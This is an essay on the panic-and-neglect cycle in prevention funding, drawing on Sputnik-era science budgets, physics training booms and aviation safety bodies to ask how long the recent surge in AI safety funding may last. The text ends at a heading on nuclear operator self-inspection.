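# How long funding surges last after a shock, and what the record suggests for AI safety

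## Why spending on prevention rises after a disaster and then falls

Governments and donors tend to spend more on preventing a disaster just after one has happened, and less as it recedes into the past. People in public health call this the panic-and-neglect cycle. It starts with a shock, which is an outbreak or other sudden event that changes how urgent a risk looks. The shock sets off a rise in money, staff and attention (a surge). When the emergency ends, other needs compete for the budget again, and spending falls toward its level just before the shock (the baseline). Sometimes it falls all the way back, but often part of the increase lasts, and how much lasts varies widely.

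This pattern matters to people who work on AI safety, meaning technical, policy and advocacy work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, because organisations have hired staff on the strength of a recent surge in attention and funding. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI risk went from a niche worry to a subject for heads of government. Within a year Britain had hosted an international summit on it and announced a public institute to test AI models. Money and staff for AI safety also grew, though the size of the increase depends on what one counts. The trigger was a capability shock, a visible advance in what AI can do, rather than a disaster, and it is unclear whether a surge of that kind fades the way epidemic funding does.

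### The phrase and the older idea behind it

In April 2017, Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, told the Skoll World Forum, a meeting of social entrepreneurs, that "what happens every time" is "panic, neglect, panic, neglect" (Edwards 2017, *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*). The Bank had recently seen support fall for an insurance-backed fund it designed after the West African Ebola epidemic to pay out quickly in the next outbreak. Fifteen donors supported the fund when Kim first talked about it, but by 2017 only Japan and Germany remained.

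Seven weeks after the speech, a group of experts convened by the Bank used the phrase in the title of a report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, 2017). The group described the habit as throwing money at a serious outbreak and then failing to fund preparedness "when the news headlines move on". Yamey, Schäferhoff, Aars and colleagues (2017) wrote about the same cycle in *Financing of international collective action for epidemic and pandemic preparedness* and judged that the world was back in the neglect phase. It is unclear who first paired "panic" with "neglect".

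The science journalist Ed Yong wrote about the idea for general readers in *The Next Plague Is Coming. Is America Ready?*, published in The Atlantic in 2018. For the article, Yong visited Kikwit, a Congolese city where Ebola killed 245 people in 1995. The equipment that protects doctors and nurses from contaminated blood had since disappeared from the city. Yong thought the United States was prone to the same forgetfulness. In *America Is Zooming Through the Pandemic Panic-Neglect Cycle*, Yong (2022) listed HIV, anthrax, SARS, Ebola and Zika as earlier examples of the cycle and complained that it was moving faster than usual with COVID-19.

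The observation is much older than the slogan. *The U-shaped Curve of Concern* (Reichman, 1991) described a version of it for tuberculosis, using a name that dates back to a 1972 conference paper. When a control programme works and case numbers fall, the need looks less compelling, so governments withdraw the money and the disease returns roughly in proportion to what they withdrew. Success alone can start this version, without any panic, because people can't see the cases that a working programme prevents.

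Poor value for money doesn't obviously explain the neglect. The International Working Group cited an expert commission's estimates that preparing the world for the next health crisis would cost $4.5 billion a year and that pandemics cost $60 billion in an average year, before counting the value of lives lost. These figures don't show how much of that loss the spending would avert, but it would pay for itself if it averted 8%.

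### Attention runs out

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of fading attention in the essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which was about American concern for the environment. Downs thought that many domestic problems pass through five stages:

1. The pre-problem stage. The condition is already bad, often worse than it will be later, but only experts and interest groups have noticed.
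2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic event wakes the public, which also believes that society can solve the problem quickly if it tries.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would take a lot of money, and that some of them would have to give up things they like.
4. Gradual decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened, others are merely bored, and by now another issue is entering stage two.
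5. The post-problem stage. The issue gets little attention, with occasional flickers.

Downs expected this pattern mainly in problems that hurt a minority of people, result from arrangements that benefit many others, and lack drama once the first event is over. Pandemic preparedness between pandemics fits the last condition very well and the other two less well.

Downs wrote that in the fifth stage, the agencies and programmes that governments created during the period of enthusiasm usually persist, and the issue gets more effort than it did before its discovery. People who cite the essay tend to leave this out. On Downs's account, then, attention can collapse while a good part of the money stays. The theory's weakness is that Downs gave no measurements and set no length for any stage, which makes it hard to refute.

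In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argues that when government acts on an issue depends on three largely independent streams. Kingdon drew on several years of interviews with officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington, mostly about health and transport. In the first stream, people come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a crash or a crisis. In the second, specialists work out proposals, sometimes for years, without a particular occasion in mind. The third is politics, including elections, the national mood and changes of personnel. When the three line up, a policy window opens, and an advocate with a finished proposal can present it as a solution to the current problem. The window closes quickly, whether because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, they try and fail, the event drops out of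 the news, or nobody had a workable proposal ready.

On this view the lasting effect of a surge depends heavily on work done before it. The Ebola timetable is a discouraging example. The epidemic began in December 2013. Three major expert panels published their lessons between November 2015 and February 2016, as it was ending. The World Bank set up its working group on paying for those lessons in November 2016, and the group reported in May 2017, when most of Kim's donors had gone. *Epidemic Failure*, a study of why states and international bodies keep repeating these mistakes, adds a phase of analysis and self-criticism after the panic (and one of arrogance and denial before it). The good proposals come in that later phase, when the chance to fund them is already passing.

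### Voters pay for rescue

Elected politicians have another reason to let spending on prevention fall, and there is quantitative evidence for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward the president's party for spending on natural disasters, and whether the reward depends on if the money is spent before or after the damage.

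The study matched county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 to federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county over the three years before each vote. Relief included compensation for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness covered flood control, emergency training and hazard planning. The regression compared each county with itself over time, removed nationwide effects specific to each election, and controlled for disaster damage and the incumbent party's previous vote in the county.

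Relief spending won votes for the president's party. Where it rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was close to zero, slightly negative, and not statistically significant.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending. A 1% increase over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending saved about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar. Including later cycles, with 4% interest and 6% yearly depreciation, raises the total to about $15 per dollar.

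People often quote the $15 return without its uncertainty. The published standard error implies a 95% range of very roughly $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down might return less. Even $3 would be a good return, but federal spending didn't reflect that. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

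Why voters behave like this is less settled than the title of the paper suggests. When Healy and Malhotra split relief into two kinds, they found that direct payments to individuals won votes, but relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. Perhaps voters don't object to spending on prevention and simply prefer direct payments. The data can't distinguish this explanation from short-sightedness, because preparedness money seldom goes to individuals, and the estimate for the portion that does is far too imprecise to use.

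Either way, a disaster may raise spending on relief rather than prevention. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told the two researchers that relief had become a higher priority partly because critics of the response to the Loma Prieta earthquake (1989) and Hurricane Andrew (1992) focused on failures to help victims. Peter Sands, who chaired the International Working Group, similarly wrote on a World Bank blog that money to respond to an outbreak is always easier to find than money to stop one. It is unclear how far the voting result applies beyond American presidents and weather disasters, for example to private foundations, which don't answer to voters.

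### The opposite view: crises ratchet spending up

In an older, respected body of work, economists argued that crises make government permanently bigger. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman studied British public spending from 1890 to 1955 in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), and found that it stayed roughly level except for steps up at the two world wars. They argued that in quiet times, voters' sense of a tolerable tax burden holds spending below what the government would like. A war makes much higher taxes acceptable. By the time it ends, people are used to the new rates, so civilian spending can replace military spending as it falls. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect. They added that wars also expose social problems that governments then feel bound to tackle.

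In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs made a related argument about the United States, drawing on the world wars and the Depression among other episodes. He argued that government expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never quite returns to its earlier path. Higgs focused more on government powers than on budgets. Emergency laws and agencies remain after the crisis, courts uphold them, and the public gets used to them. Some people also benefit from each new programme and organise to defend it after everyone else has lost interest. Whether a programme gains a constituency of this kind matters a good deal in research on how long agencies and reforms survive.

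The ratchet and the panic-and-neglect cycle contradict each other less than they seem to, because total spending can stay up while spending on a particular programme falls. Peacock and Wiseman explained why the total stays up after a war. In their account, the war budget shrinks and other spending takes its place. Healy and Malhotra's figures include a small example. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal preparedness spending, including grants to fire departments that were mostly about terrorism, rose from $1.75 a person in the 2000 election cycle to $3.55 in the 2004 cycle. Without those grants, spending on preparedness for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell by two-thirds, from $1.59 a person to $0.53.

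### What kind of money it is

How long the extra spending lasts also depends on the legal form of the money. In the United States, a base appropriation is part of the regular yearly budget. Negotiators usually take it as their starting point the next year, so an agency that wants to keep it only has to prevent cuts. A supplemental appropriation is one-off money that Congress votes outside the regular budget, usually in an emergency. It can be very large and come very fast, partly because Congress often exempts emergency money from its own spending limits, so nobody has to cut another programme to make room. But it normally adds nothing to the next year's starting point, so the agency must win a new vote to continue the work after public alarm has faded. A sensible manager will therefore spend supplemental money on vaccines and equipment, and hesitate to hire permanent staff with it.

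Congress first authorises a programme, which sets what it may spend, and then appropriates the funds. The amount appropriated can be much lower than the amount authorised. In Reichman's figures, federal project grants for tuberculosis control stood at over $20 million in 1969. By 1972 Congress had replaced them with general grants that states could use for other things. The project grants returned in 1982 at $1 million. For 1991 Congress authorised $36 million and appropriated $9.1 million, at a time when national case rates had risen by 9.4% in the latest year.

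Even a base appropriation buys less over time if nobody raises it, and no one has to vote for the cut. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, spent just under $220 million on tuberculosis research in 2012, the same as in 2009. Its research costs had risen 7.4% over those years, according to TB Online, so the same sum bought about 7% less research. At 3% inflation, a budget that stays flat for ten years loses about a quarter of its value.

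### Measuring what survives

To compare surges as different as Sputnik and Ebola one needs a common measure. The retention ratio is the share of a surge that is still there at some later date:

retention ratio = (later level − baseline) ÷ (peak − baseline)

All the amounts have to be in constant prices. Suppose an agency spent 100 a year before a shock and 500 at the peak, and some years later it spends 300. The surge was 400, of which 200 remains, so the ratio is 0.5. But if prices have risen 40% since the peak, the later 300 is worth only 300 ÷ 1.4, or 214, in peak-year money. Only 114 of the 400 then remains, and the ratio drops to 0.29. A ratio of zero means that spending is back where it began. A negative ratio means that spending is lower than before the shock, and a ratio above 1 means that it has passed the level taken as its peak.

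The ratio is sensitive to the year chosen for the later level, and emergency money in the peak lowers it. Suppose 250 of the 500 at the peak was a supplemental appropriation for vaccines, and the base had risen from 100 to 250. If the base then holds at 250 in real terms, the ratio is 150 ÷ 400, or 0.375, which looks like a collapse even though the agency has kept all of its permanent increase. It therefore helps to calculate the ratio twice where the records allow, once for all the money and once for the base alone.

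## Sputnik and American science funding, 1957 to the 1970s

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The satellite harmed nobody, but the rocket alarmed Americans because a country that could launch a satellite could presumably also launch a nuclear warhead at them. A month later, the Soviets launched a second, much heavier satellite carrying a dog. This was closer to a capability shock than to an epidemic, since people were reacting to what a rival had shown it could do and guessing what else it could do.

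### New agencies within a year

In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run space work and other advanced projects. By then a Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson had held 20 meetings on satellites and missiles and unanimously called for more spending on both. President Eisenhower sent Congress a bill for a civilian space agency in April and signed it in July. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on October 1, three days before the first anniversary of Sputnik's launch. In September Eisenhower also signed the National Defense Education Act, which put about $1 billion over four years into student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

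The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for university research, already existed, but its budget nearly tripled in a single year. NASA grew out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had about 8,000 employees in 1958, according to the *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976).

| Fiscal year | NSF ($ million) | NACA, then NASA ($ million) |
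|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 50 | about 100 |
| 1959 | 133 | 331 |
| 1960 | 159 | 524 |
| 1961 | 175 | 964 |
| 1962 | 261 | 1,825 |
| 1965 | 416 | 5,250 |
| 1968 | 500 | 4,587 |

These amounts are in the prices of the time. Fiscal 1958 began in July 1957, so it works as a baseline.

Most of NASA's growth followed a second shock, when the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on April 12, 1961. Eisenhower's last budget, that January, had asked for $1.11 billion for the agency. On May 25 President Kennedy called for a moon landing before the end of the decade, and the next day the administration asked Congress for another $549 million, about half the amount of Eisenhower's request. Van Nimmen and colleagues write that until then NASA had been quite unsure of its support beyond its first crewed flights.

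### Plans that Sputnik hurried along

Some historians think the panic mostly sped up changes that people already wanted. The historian of science David Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, found that newspapers and officials were warning about Soviet science as early as 1954. That November, the New York Times reported on its front page that Russia was overtaking America in training technicians. Barbara Clowse, whose 1981 history of the education act Kaiser cites, concluded that the act's backers used Sputnik as a "Trojan horse" for a new policy of federal aid to education. Ten years before the launch, a presidential commission had urged the country to send more people to college.

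The growth of the National Science Foundation's budget looks like one of Kingdon's policy windows, in which an event creates an opportunity to adopt an existing proposal. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran American research during the war, proposed a foundation with $33.5 million in its first year and $122.5 million by its fifth. Congress gave the foundation $3.5 million for its first full year, 1952, according to *The National Science Foundation*, by the agency's historian George Mazuzan. The budget had already more than doubled before Sputnik launched, from $16 million in 1956 to $39 million in 1957. In 1959 it passed Bush's fifth-year figure, before adjusting for inflation.

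The argument works less well for NASA. The agency inherited an Army rocket team and satellite projects that were already under way. But early in 1958 the official position of its predecessor, NACA, was that it neither wanted nor expected more than its traditional research role in space. The plans of 1957 would probably not have led to a $5 billion agency by 1965 without Sputnik, Gagarin's flight or a similar shock.

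### How much of the money stayed

NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4% in 1966 and was just under 1% by 1975. People often quote that drop, but it exaggerates the loss, because total federal spending was growing. In 1998 dollars, according to the federal budget series *Space Activities of the U.S. Government*, NASA went from $23.52 billion in 1965 to $9.58 billion in 1975. NACA's $100 million comes to roughly $0.49 billion in the same prices, so the retention ratio is

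(9.58 − 0.49) ÷ (23.52 − 0.49) = 0.39

Using NASA's own first budget as the baseline hardly changes the result, giving 0.36. The price index matters more. The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset* uses an index designed for aerospace projects, whose costs rose faster than prices in general. With that index, NASA kept about 0.31 of its surge.

Since 1975, after the fall, NASA's budget has stayed between $22 billion and $36 billion in 2025 dollars. The 2026 figure of $24.4 billion gives a ratio of 0.33. The Planetary Society's *FY2026 NASA Historical Budget with Proposed Cut Context* shows that the White House's proposed cut for 2026 would have left the agency with its smallest budget since 1961. Congress rejected nearly all of the cut.

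The National Science Foundation's funding held up much better than NASA's overall, but one of the foundation's two main accounts grew while the other shrank. The table gives NASA's funding in 1998 dollars and the foundation's in 2018 dollars.

| Budget | 1958 | Peak | 1975 | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | $0.49 billion | $23.52 billion (1965) | $9.58 billion | 0.39 |
| NSF, total | $340 million | $2,872 million (1968) | $2,661 million | 0.92 |
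| NSF, research | $188 million | $2,011 million (1966) | $2,231 million | 1.12 |
| NSF, education | $132 million | $773 million (1968) | $284 million | 0.24 |

Research spending rose above its 1960s peak, partly because the foundation took over work that the military had stopped funding. The education account, which funded programs such as graduate fellowships and courses for science teachers, kept shrinking. By 1983 it was down to $50 million, well below its level before Sputnik, which gives a ratio of −0.13.

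NASA's accounts show a similar split at the start of its decline. Between 1965 and 1968 the agency's total commitments fell 18% in cash terms. Construction of new facilities fell 88%, while the account for staff and running its research centres rose 3%. By 1962 contractors received about 90% of NASA's spending, and an agency can let a contract run out more easily than it can close a laboratory.

Apart from a few small supplements, Congress funded NASA through the regular yearly budget, not with emergency money that later lapsed. Regular appropriations may be easier to keep than supplemental ones, but they didn't prevent the cuts to Apollo.

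### The boom and bust in physics

The education money fed a training boom that was well under way before 1957. Just before the Second World War, the yearly number of new US physics PhDs was on course to double in 18 years, but between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years. The armed forces funded nearly all of the research behind this growth, providing 96% of the money for academic physics in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to Kaiser's lecture *Cold War Classroom* (2020).

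Kaiser compares what followed to a speculative bubble, in which hype draws attention, attention amplifies the hype, and the resulting money seems to confirm it. The hype came from an estimate by Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many students a year in science and engineering as the United States. DeWitt gave warnings with the estimate, including that many of the Soviet students were taking correspondence courses with no laboratory work, but newspapers, the CIA and members of Congress repeated the ratio without them.

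The ratio was also wrong for physics, the subject people cared about most, in which the United States was producing twice as many graduates as the Soviet Union. DeWitt's data gave that ratio only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, excluding science and mathematics. Anyone could have checked the ratio against DeWitt's published tables, but few people had a reason to. The physicist Hans Bethe used it in radio talks without knowing where it came from.

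After Sputnik amplified the claim, the education act paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships in its first four years, or 1,750 a year. American universities were then awarding about 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. Kaiser calls this a 70% increase in the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences. That figure must be too high, because some fellowships went to the humanities, but the increase was still very large. The number of universities awarding physics PhDs rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970.

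Until the mid-1960s, more employers than job seekers signed up with the American Institute of Physics placement service. By 1968 the service had nearly four applicants for each advertised job, and in 1971 it had 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs. The service covered only part of the job market, and some applicants may already have had work, but those limitations probably don't explain such a large change. A 1964 report had predicted a shortage of physicists by 1970, but the shortage that came was of jobs, according to a history of the period by Optica, the optics society.

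American science suffered several setbacks at once. Defense Department auditors questioned whether basic research on campuses was worth the money, and students protested against the Pentagon's presence there. The government ended draft deferments for undergraduates in 1967 and for graduate students two years later. In the early 1970s, détente and a weak economy led to cuts in defence and education. The number of new physics PhDs peaked in 1971 and had fallen 47% by 1980, compared with an 8% fall across all subjects.

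In economic terms, this looks like an ordinary cut in demand. The word "bubble" fits the talk about Soviet graduates better than it fits the jobs, since employers did want physicists in 1960, when the government was paying for them.

A training system can also fail without any cuts. A field with 10,000 posts that loses 3% of its people each year and adds 7% more posts needs 1,000 new people a year. If growth stops, it needs only 300, even though nobody has lost a job. But a PhD takes five or six years, so universities keep producing 1,000 graduates a year from students who enrolled while the field was growing, and about 700 in each class are left without a post. Physics had the further problem that some of the demand for PhDs came from the expansion of training itself, since every new PhD programme had to hire professors. The same arithmetic applies to any field that trains people in the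 expectation of growth, including AI safety.

### Alarm, boom and bust

The demographer Michael Teitelbaum argues in *Falling Behind?* (2014) that the United States has gone through five cycles of alarm, boom and bust in its scientific workforce since the Second World War. Each cycle begins with warnings that the country has too few scientists and engineers. The government responds, and the number entering the workforce booms. Then circumstances change, demand drops, and the newest graduates face a bad job market. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, adds that a bust discourages the next group of talented students, which makes another alarm more likely.

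The cycle of the 1980s looks a lot like the one after Sputnik. From 1986 the leaders of the National Science Foundation warned that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010, based on a projection that ignored demand. Funding rose anyway, helped by Reagan's defence spending and fear of Japanese competition, and the number of physics PhDs awarded each year climbed nearly to its earlier peak. After the Cold War ended, the number fell, and by 2002 it was 26% below its 1990s high. By then the foundation had also broken up the office that made the projection.

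A later case shows that a bust can happen even when funding only levels off. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion, without a disaster to prompt it, and then held it roughly flat. Universities had built laboratories and hired researchers whose pay depended on winning more grants, so applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing. The share of research applications that NIH funded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006, which was a bust for young researchers. The agency still kept much of its gain, because its budget never fell below the 2003 level in cash terms, though inflation reduced its value by roughly a fifth over the next ten years.

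### Rivalry, or a goal that ended

Apollo may have shrunk while so much else lasted because the rivalry with the Soviet Union eased around 1970. Another possible reason is that Apollo had a goal that could be completed, landing people on the Moon. Military space spending offers a rough test of these explanations, since it had the same rival but no such endpoint.

| Change in constant prices | NASA | Defense Department space budget |
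|---|---|---|
| 1965 to 1969 | −32% | +15% |
| 1969 to 1972 | −28% | −40% |
| 1972 to 1982 | −12% | +129% |

In the first period, an easing of the rivalry can't explain NASA's cuts, because military space spending was still rising while NASA lost almost a third of its budget. All of that loss came before the first moon landing, in July 1969. The money dropped when engineers had finished designing and building. Spending on Apollo alone peaked in 1966, according to Van Nimmen and colleagues' figures. Both budgets fell between 1969 and 1972, which fits an easing of the rivalry and a general squeeze on federal spending equally well. After that, tension with the Soviet Union returned and the military space budget more than doubled, overtaking NASA's in 1982. Rivalry could still raise money for space, but NASA got none of the increase.

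The rivalry is the better explanation for physics training. Kaiser compared several countries and found that the number of physicists grew about as steeply in the Soviet Union as in the United States. In Britain, which had a similar university system but no such rivalry, physics PhDs grew no faster than those in other subjects in the decade after Sputnik. The number of American physics PhDs then twice rose and fell with defence spending.

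Neither explanation does much to account for the programmes that carried on. ARPA lost its original purpose almost immediately. In 1958 its director turned down an Air Force plan for crewed flight because the White House saw no role for the military there, according to *Birth of NASA*. ARPA handed its scientific satellites and moon probes to NASA, moved into other fields, and later funded the computer network that led to the internet. It still exists, as DARPA. The education act's student loans, later called Perkins Loans, ran until 2017, whereas its grants for school equipment have had no money since 1978. The loans had new borrowers every year, colleges relied on the borrowers' fees, and the loans were useful whether or not the Soviet Union was ahead.

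## Safety bodies created after aviation and nuclear accidents, 1956 to today

Some safety bodies created after aviation and nuclear accidents have lasted for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, was created in response to a series of collisions in the 1950s. American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Both still exist, and neither has had a cut like NASA's after 1965. But both have missed dangers they were meant to catch, and since 2025 the US government has weakened some of the arrangements that protect regulators and investigators in these industries.

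### Midair collisions and the Federal Aviation Act

On June 30, 1956, two airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart. An hour and a half later they collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, a history of the accident, a controller in Salt Lake City had position reports from both planes about 18 minutes before the crash, which put them at the same altitude and due at the same line on the map at the same minute. But the planes were outside controlled airspace, where the rules left pilots to see and avoid each other, so the controller had no duty to warn them.

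Experts had feared a crash like this for years. The United States had 80 midair collisions between 1950 and 1955, though none involved two large airliners. Air traffic had more than doubled since the war, while funding for the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which ran air traffic control, fell in the early 1950s. A government study warned in 1955 that improvements were critically needed. In February 1956 President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to draw up a plan, which Curtis was still working on when the planes collided.

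The plan came out in May 1957 and recommended an independent aviation agency. Congress didn't create one until August 1958, after two more collisions that spring, both between military and civilian aircraft. *Air Law*, a law review note from the time, concluded that it took "several major air tragedies" to get Congress to act.

This is another of Kingdon's policy windows. It stayed open longer than the one after Ebola because planes kept colliding while the federal government considered the plan.

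The old agency's funding rose after the Grand Canyon collision, and growing air traffic was another reason to keep spending. Takeoffs and landings handled by FAA towers rose by 112% between mid-1959 and mid-1969, according to the FAA's *Brief History*. Delays were costing the airlines millions of dollars, so they wanted a bigger air traffic system whether or not people still remembered the collision.

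In 1970 Congress created a trust fund for aviation, financed by taxes on domestic tickets (now 7.5% of the fare, plus a fee for each flight), fuel and cargo. The government may spend the money only on aviation. Income from these taxes tends to rise with traffic and doesn't depend on public alarm, an advantage that few disease programmes have.

The fund still depends on Congress, which votes each year on how much the FAA may spend and must periodically renew the taxes. In the summer of 2011, Congress let the taxes lapse for two weeks during a dispute over other matters. The FAA sent about 4,000 employees home without pay, and most airlines raised their fares by the amount of the lapsed tax.

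### Separating investigation from regulation

A regulator that investigates a crash may have to find fault with its own rules, inspectors or controllers. The 1958 act avoided this conflict of interest by leaving accident investigation with a separate body, the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 1967 Congress moved the FAA into the new Department of Transportation and created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the same department. The NTSB started with 185 staff from the Civil Aeronautics Board's safety bureau, according to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*.

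In 1974 Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the lawmakers' reason, that an investigating agency must be "totally separate and independent" from any other. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. It can only publish the responses to its recommendations and label inadequate ones unacceptable.

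Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations the NTSB has closed. That figure leaves out roughly 2,800 still open, which presumably include many of the difficult ones. The NTSB also cannot enforce its recommendations, so even critical ones can fail. After a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario in 1972, the NTSB recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 a cargo door came off another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

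The NTSB's budget has grown slowly without a big surge, so there is no peak from which to calculate a retention ratio. OpenTheBooks' *National Transportation Safety Board* lists spending of $4 million in 1968 and $127 million in 2023, more than three times as much after inflation. The agency costs about 38 cents a year for each American, which probably makes it an unattractive target for budget cuts.

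### Reporting near misses to NASA

Near misses happen much more often than crashes, but the people who know about them have reasons to keep quiet. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. A United crew had made the same mistake weeks before and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

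The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 it handed the job to NASA, which knew about aviation and had no power over pilots. The programme is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and it works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a report of something that went wrong or nearly did.
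2. Analysts read it and may call the person to ask for details.
3. They remove names and other identifying information, warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards, and add the report to a public database.
4. If the FAA later finds that the person broke a rule by accident, it will generally waive the penalty, provided that they filed the report within ten days.

The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system is good for identifying hazards, but it can't measure how common they are, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

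In the late 1990s the FAA began to extend the idea to programmes within airlines. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives the example of a crew that landed on a taxiway by mistake in 2017. The crew reported the mistake and said they could see only the taxiway lights. Water had flooded an electrical box and put out the runway lights. An investigation aimed at punishing someone might have taken longer to find this out.

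### The joint safety team and the 83% figure

The crashes of a ValuJet plane in May 1996 and TWA Flight 800 that July killed 340 people. In August the White House set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) describes how the government and industry developed several overlapping responses at once. In February 1997 the commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

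This effort produced the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which the FAA and the aviation industry study accidents and, increasingly, data from ordinary flights. They agree on which risks are most worth reducing, and airlines then adopt the fixes voluntarily. By 2018, CAST members had adopted more than 100 fixes, and the airlines in its partner data programme flew 99% of US commercial operations.

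One fix involved a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Pilots' reports and flight data showed that it sometimes went off when nothing was wrong, and that crews were learning to ignore it. The team found the causes of the false alarms and reduced them. Any single airline would have found the pattern harder to see.

The FAA reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", though people often cite the drop as CAST's achievement. The 83% figure also has problems.

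GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, described the original goal as 80% fewer fatal accidents per million flight hours by 2007. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) instead measures deaths in full planeloads, so a crash that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5. This is reasonable if the aim is to save lives, but it means a single crash can change the figure sharply. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over 23 years, which add up to 13.9 full planeloads, or 0.6 a year. One crash with no survivors would add as much as about 20 months of accidents at that rate.

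The choice of baseline probably contributed to the 83% fall too. US airlines had almost no deaths in 1998, so measuring the fall from that year alone would make little sense. The comparison presumably uses an average that includes some of the bad years just before 1998.

Flying was also getting safer long before 1997, all over the world. Werfelman (2024), in *Steady Improvement*, reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half every decade for five decades. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, gives these worldwide figures from the same research:

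| Period | Risk of death for each boarding | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

By the FAA's figure, 17% of American risk remained after CAST's first decade, about a third of the 50% that would have remained if risk had halved in line with the trend. That difference is a generous upper estimate of what CAST achieved, because new aircraft and regulations must account for part of it, and luck may too.

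Some of the improvement came too early for CAST to have caused it. *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) examined NTSB reports on 558 airline mishaps, most of them presumably far less serious than a crash. The share involving pilot error fell from 42% in 1983–87 to 25% in 1998–2002, while the overall mishap rate hardly changed. Better cockpit equipment and training were reducing pilot error for years before CAST existed. CAST probably sped up a decline already under way, but it's hard to say by how much.

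### The Boeing 737 MAX

The figures for US airlines leave out the worst recent failure of American aviation regulation. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and hadn't mentioned the software in the pilots' manual.

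The FAA had approved the MAX's design but delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Regulators in many industries do something similar, because manufacturers have far more engineers and know their products best. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the planes would have about 15 more fatal crashes over their lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency sent pilots instructions on how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

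Reporting systems didn't help much here, since pilots can't report a hazard they don't know about. In December 2020, 62 years after the Federal Aviation Act, Congress responded to this new shock with a law that tightened control over the employees who certify planes on the FAA's behalf and better protected them from pressure by their employers.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

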